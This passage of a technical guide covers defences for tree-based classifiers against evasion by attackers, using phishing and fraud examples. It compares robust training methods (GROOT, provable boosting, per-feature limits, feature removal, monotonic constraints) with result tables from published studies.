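On the digits, an attacker needed changes five times as large to fool the robust model, which was just as accurate as the ordinary one. On cod-rna, the robust model lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy and gained little robustness. The attack used for this table finds small changes but not always the smallest. In an exact search on cod-rna, the average smallest change that fooled the model rose from 0.034 for the ordinary model to 0.054 for the robust one. That is a larger gain than the attack showed, but still small for the accuracy lost.

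The image results are a poor guide to what a fraud team should expect, because most digit pixels are fully black or fully white. The algorithm can move a threshold to the empty middle of the range without misclassifying anything. Columns such as age and amount often have no such gap. The breast cancer dataset is an encouraging exception, but its test set has only 137 rows, and the gain in accuracy comes from classifying two more of them correctly.

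### Provable bounds for boosted trees

The four-case shortcut doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model. Andriushchenko and Hein instead train boosted trees on a bound that limits the damage any permitted attack can do. For each training row, their algorithm finds the worst leaf the row can reach in each existing tree and adds up the values of those leaves. No permitted attack can do more damage than this sum, because the most it could do is reach all of those leaves at once.

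When the algorithm adds a tree, it chooses the splits and leaf values that minimise the loss at this worst total. It then prunes the tree until adding it lowers the bound on the training loss. With depth-1 trees, it can use the exact worst case instead of a bound.

In the example's depth-1 boosted model, if an attacker can reverse A, the loss uses a score of 0.20 instead of 4.19 for a site that all three features flag. If attackers could reverse A for every site, any weight on A would lower every site's worst-case score, so the best weight for A would be zero.

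Andriushchenko and Hein compared their method with that of Chen and colleagues, using trees of depth 4. The table gives the ordinary error and the robust error in percent.

| Dataset | Error, ordinary trees | Error, Chen and colleagues | Error, provable method | Robust error, Chen and colleagues | Robust error, provable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
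| Diabetes | 22.7 | 22.1 | 27.3 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Genetics (cod-rna) | 3.4 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Signs: speed limit 100 and roadworks | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Signs: speed limits 30 and 70 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 28.8 | 20.9 |

The provable method had a lower robust error than the four-case method on all eight datasets, but a higher ordinary error on five of them, most clearly on diabetes. For the speed limit and roadworks signs, ordinary trees had a robust error of 6.0%, which was lower than the four-case method's, so that method made the model more vulnerable to attack. A team should therefore test its robust model against attacks before relying on it.

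The better bound makes training slower. With n rows, training time grows as n² in the worst case, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

### Faster training

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a formula for the worst-case Gini impurity, so their program, GROOT, doesn't need to search for it. The attacker does the most damage by giving both branches the same mix of classes. If only malicious rows can move, the number that should end up on the left is

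x = [L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀] / (L₀ + R₀)

Here L₀ and R₀ are the numbers of harmless rows on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ are the numbers of malicious rows on each side that can't move, and I₁ is the number that can. If any malicious site can buy an old domain, and the left side holds the older domains, then L₀ = 44, R₀ = 6, L₁ = 6, R₁ = 0 and I₁ = 44, so x = 38. After 38 malicious sites move, both sides are half malicious, and the split on A no longer separates malicious sites from harmless ones. GROOT also passes the moved rows to the branches below, so it accounts for the attack when choosing later splits.

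Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets, against attackers who could shift every feature by up to 0.1. Average accuracy under attack was 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for the four-case shortcut and 77% for GROOT. TREANT, an earlier program that tries every attack a user's rules allow, also scored 77% but took about 100 times as long to train as GROOT. The four-case shortcut was about as fast as GROOT, so the formula's only advantage over it was two points of accuracy.

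*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared these methods on six datasets, with each method's settings tuned. The results were most striking on a card-fraud dataset, where the attacker could shift each feature by only 0.00015.

| Method on the fraud data | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
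| Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Four-case forest | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Four-case boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 |
| Provably robust boosting, depth 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |

GROOT removed nearly all of the weakness with about two extra seconds of training. The provable method did slightly better but took over a thousand times as long. Gerlach and colleagues are unsure why the boosted version of the four-case method did so badly in their experiments. On the German credit data and a census dataset, plain forests lost at most three points under attack, so robust training could not have helped much there.

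Verification time also matters because a team that tunes its model for robustness has to verify every candidate, and GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train.

Gerlach and colleagues set the size of the attack to the shift that defeats about 10% of a plain forest's correct predictions. On the fraud data, that shift defeated 87% of the correct predictions of the plain forest in the main comparison, so a size that suits one forest may not suit another. The procedure also has a drawback for an audit, because it bases the attacker's reach on the model. A shift of 0.00015, for example, is far smaller than the change an attacker could make by buying an old domain.

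### A separate limit for each feature

A defender who knows that the dominant feature is easy to manipulate can tell the training algorithm so. Chen and colleagues point out that each feature can have its own ε. Vos and Verwer go further and let the user choose one of these settings for each feature:

- attackers can't change it
- they can only raise it, or only lower it
- they can set it to any value
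- they can shift it by a given distance, which may differ between up and down

The user can also specify that only malicious rows move, since honest site owners don't try to look like phishers. This affects the choice of split. In the 90-day example, A's worst-case impurity is 0.480 if both classes move, but 0.375 if only the malicious rows do, which is the same as B's.

Another setting, ρ, is the share of movable rows that move. Suppose any malicious site can set A to harmless. A stays at the root as long as ρ is below 32%. Above that, B or C takes the root, but the tree still uses A when B and C disagree, so a depth-3 tree still follows the majority rule. A drops out of the tree only when ρ is above 86%.

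Robust splitting therefore helps little if the dominant feature is a yes-or-no feature that attackers can set freely, because the tree either makes the same decisions as before or ignores the feature. If the feature is numeric, the tree can instead keep it but use thresholds that attackers can't easily cross.

### When the limit is wrong

The table shows what a depth-3 tree learns in the example under different assumptions, with ρ at 100%. When only B and C are left and they disagree, the tree chooses at random.

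| Features that attackers supposedly set at will | What the tree uses | Accuracy without an attack | Detection if every attacker sets A to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 89.25% | 56.25% |
| A | B and C | 75% | 75% |
| B and C | A | 88% | 0% |
| A, B and C | nothing | 50% | – |

If the team wrongly marks A as easy to change, it loses 14.25 percentage points of accuracy for no benefit. Wrongly marking B and C is much worse because it produces the one-feature rule, which an attacker can always evade by changing A. Marking every feature as easy to change leaves the algorithm with no useful split.

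A single limit for all features can cause the same mistake without anyone noticing. As in the small-shift attacks, a shift of at most 0.3 can't move a yes-or-no feature across its threshold, so the feature's ambiguity set is empty. The algorithm then treats the feature as impossible to fake and favors splits on it over splits on numeric features that are much harder to change. In a phishing detector, this could increase the reliance on the site's certificate, which was already the weak point in the study by Allagan and colleagues.

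Setting the limit too wide can also reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained the cod-rna model for shifts of up to 0.2, although shifts averaging 0.054 were enough to make the finished model misclassify. The wide limit may explain part of the lost accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein report that their models consistently lost accuracy as the limit increased.

Training a model against one kind of attack can weaken it against another. Kantchelian and colleagues added successful evasions to the training data of a boosted model, which made the model harder to evade by changing a few features but easier to evade by making small changes to many. Vos and Verwer conclude that the attacks assumed in training must closely match the real ones.

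Their own comparison used the same limit for every feature. Chen and colleagues and Andriushchenko and Hein also used a single limit within each dataset. These experiments therefore don't show how much a model's reliance on a dominant feature falls when only that feature gets a wide limit.

### Removing the feature

Removing the feature is the simplest remedy, and the loss of accuracy is easy to predict because it equals the drop-column importance, which is 14.25 percentage points in the example. Removal is clearly right if the feature leaks the outcome, since the model would not have had that extra accuracy in actual use.

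If the feature is honest but easy to fake, removal pays off only when faking is common. Suppose a share t of malicious sites set A to harmless. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless sites, the majority rule's accuracy is

89.25% − 16.5t

where t = 1 means all of them. A model without A stays at 75%, so removal wins only if t is above 86%. This is also the point at which robust splitting drops A. If the team cares only about detection, removal wins above 43%, but false alarms rise from 10.75% to 25% of harmless sites.

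Removing A also means removing any feature that carries the same information, such as the registration date if A is the domain's age. The team should then repeat its audit on the retrained model, because another feature will now be the strongest, and it may be easier to fake than A.

### Keeping only the most important features

Teams often remove features for a different reason, to make a model faster or to reduce overfitting. They normally keep the features that predict best. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether this also makes models more robust. They used a malware dataset with 16 classes, over 260 features and more than 11,000 samples, and tried four methods:

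- keeping the features with the highest permutation importance
- keeping the features that share the most information with the outcome when considered one at a time
- removing the least important feature repeatedly and retraining each time
- replacing the features with a smaller number of combinations of them (principal component analysis)

There were three kinds of attack. The first reversed 5% or 15% of the training labels. The second planted a faint pattern in a fifth of the training rows and gave those rows a label chosen by the attacker, so that the pattern would trigger that label later. The third added the same small number to the features of all test rows.

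No method made random forests more robust against every attack. Selection by permutation importance helped against the two attacks on the training data and against the larger shift, but it made the smaller shift more harmful. Selection by shared information made forests less robust in every case except the larger shift. Repeated removal made them less robust in most cases, and principal components made both shifts more harmful. Single decision trees gained more consistently from the two selection methods, so results for one tree may not apply to a forest.

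Meymani and Razavi-Far measure success by how much the reduction shrinks the accuracy loss from an attack. The three-feature example shows a problem with this score. If all attackers set A to harmless, the majority rule's accuracy falls by 16.5 points, from 89.25% to 72.75%. A model without A loses nothing, so removing A scores +16.5. But that model's accuracy is 75% with or without an attack, which is only 2.25 points higher than the majority rule's accuracy under attack.

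Keeping only A, the best predictor, has the opposite result. Accuracy falls from 88% to 44% under attack, which gives a score of −27.5. Selecting features by importance can therefore create the dependence an auditor is trying to remove. The study doesn't test removing a dominant feature, and it leaves attacks tailored to single rows for later work.

### Making the feature harder to fake

Changing how the system measures a feature can make it harder to manipulate without lowering accuracy. If a phishing model uses the date a domain was first registered, the operator of a phishing site can buy an old domain to make the site appear older. If the model instead used the time since the domain last changed hands, the purchase would reset that time to zero. The team would have to check that the new feature predicts as well as the old one.

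The benefit of making A harder to change depends on what else the attacker could change. If A costs 1 to change and B and C cost 4 each, the median minimal evasion cost for the majority rule is 5, and raising A's cost to 4 lifts the median to 8. If all three features cost 1, the median is 2 and stays there however high A's cost goes, because attackers can change B and C instead. Under the one-feature rule, attackers have no alternative to changing A, so the median rises with A's cost.

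A second source helps when someone falsifies a value or a data feed breaks. Suppose a second supplier's record exposes 90% of falsified domain ages, and the two records also disagree by accident for 1% of harmless sites. The system treats A as indicating "malicious" whenever they disagree. If every attacker whose domain looks suspicious falsifies its age, the majority rule detects 86% of malicious sites instead of 56%, while false alarms rise by a third of a percentage point.

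The check fails against an attacker who buys an old domain, because both suppliers then correctly report that it is old. The suppliers also have to be independent, because if both copy the same registry, both will repeat its errors.

### Limiting the effect to one direction

XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn let the user impose a monotonic constraint, so the model's output may only rise, or only fall, as a feature increases. They reject splits that would break this rule.

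Such a constraint fully protects a feature that attackers can only increase, provided the model's suspicion score can never fall as the feature increases. For example, a malware writer may find it easy to add harmless-looking code to a file but hard to delete the code that does the damage. If the features count suspicious items and the score never falls as a count rises, adding code can't make the file look safer.

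Monotonic constraints are a poor fit for domain age. Attackers want their domains to look older, so a protective constraint would have to stop suspicion from falling with age. Older domains are safer in the data, so a model under that constraint could make little or no use of age. The opposite constraint, which stops suspicion from rising with age, fits the data, but attackers would gain as much as before from buying an old domain.

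The constraint that fits the data is still useful against accidents because it rules out glitches in that feature. It also shortens the sweep, since the auditor only has to test the most favourable value an attacker can reach.

### Robustness without modelling the attack

All the robust training methods above need an estimate of what attackers can do. The Delft master's thesis *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting* (Buijs, 2020) looks for methods that don't. Its main method draws a box around the harmless training rows in each leaf that predicts "harmless", running from the lowest to the highest value of every feature among those rows. A new row that reaches the leaf but falls outside the box counts as malicious, so an attacker has to stay within the harmless range of every feature, including those the tree never tests.

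Two further versions also change the split rule. One minimises the number of malicious training rows inside the boxes, and the other maximises the distance between the threshold and the box. The table gives the accuracy of single trees and the average total change an attacker needs to make to the features, which are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Boxes only | Fewest malicious rows | Greatest distance |
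|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 98.6%, 0.108 | 89.1%, 0.207 | 94.2%, 0.161 | 89.9%, 0.223 |
| Breast cancer | 95.7%, 0.042 | 94.2%, 0.788 | 95.7%, 1.074 | 91.3%, 1.330 |
| Diabetes | 75.3%, 0.057 | 72.7%, 0.091 | 79.2%, 0.130 | 64.9%, 0.250 |
| Ionosphere | 86.1%, 0.180 | 94.4%, 0.726 | 88.9%, 1.314 | 91.7%, 0.855 |
| Wine | 74.4%, 0.050 | 72.3%, 0.079 | 72.3%, 0.074 | 68.9%, 0.139 |

Every version made the trees harder to evade, and the gain on breast cancer was very large. The accuracy figures are less certain because the test sets are small. In the ionosphere data, one row changes accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points. On diabetes, the greatest-distance tree was about as accurate as a model that always predicts the more common outcome.

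Buijs also compared the best of these approaches with an attack-aware method by Vos. For single trees, the thesis reports 3.17% better accuracy and 5.5% lower robustness on average. For random forests, it reports 2.37% better accuracy and 2.87% better robustness, but those forests had only 5 or 10 trees.

The thesis offers evidence on whether using more features makes a tree harder to evade. Buijs trained 100 trees on each of two datasets and compared the number of features that attackers had to change with the total size of the change. The rank correlation was 0.566 on diabetes but −0.248 on wine, where the plot showed no clear relation. Using more features may therefore help on some data and not on others.

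Boxes have no effect in the three-feature example because, with enough training rows, harmless sites include every combination of A, B and C, so each box fills its whole leaf. The method needs numeric features with ranges in which harmless rows are rare.

### Choosing a remedy

The table includes the remedies from the two previous sections. A team can combine several of them, and can harden a feature or add a second source alongside any of the others.

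| Remedy | When it works | Cost in accuracy | Test that shows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger minimum leaf size | The trees have memorised the feature | Usually small | The feature's share falls on training rows while accuracy on held-out rows stays the same |
| Feature subsampling per tree | The weaker features together nearly match the dominant one | None in the example; depends on the weaker features | More sites stay detected in the sweep of the dominant feature |
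| Separate trees for separate feature groups | Attackers can change only a few groups, and each group predicts fairly well | 3.6 points on spam, 11 on wine | Changing any permitted number of groups leaves most votes correct |
| Robust splitting or provable boosting | Attackers or noise can shift values only a little | None on digits, up to 8.5 points on cod-rna | An exact search finds fewer evasions within the limit |
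| Wide limit for the dominant feature alone | The feature is numeric and large changes are hard | Untested on real data; as high as removal if the limit is "any value" | The sweep changes fewer outputs, and the cheapest evasion costs more |
| Removal | The feature leaks the outcome, or nearly all attackers fake it | The drop-column importance, 14.25 points in the example | The cheapest evasion of the retrained model costs more |
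| Harder collection | Attackers have no cheaper feature to change | None if the new feature predicts equally well | The minimal evasion cost rises under the new prices |
| Second source | Values are false or a feed is broken, and the sources are independent | A third of a point more false alarms in the example | Planted false values and simulated outages trigger the check |
| Monotonic constraint | Attackers can only move the feature in the direction that raises suspicion | Small if the constraint fits the data, otherwise most of the feature's value | No reachable value of the feature lowers the score |
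| Boxes around harmless rows | Features are numeric and harmless rows cover narrow ranges | From a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 8.3 | Evasions need larger changes, and false alarms on new harmless rows stay acceptable |
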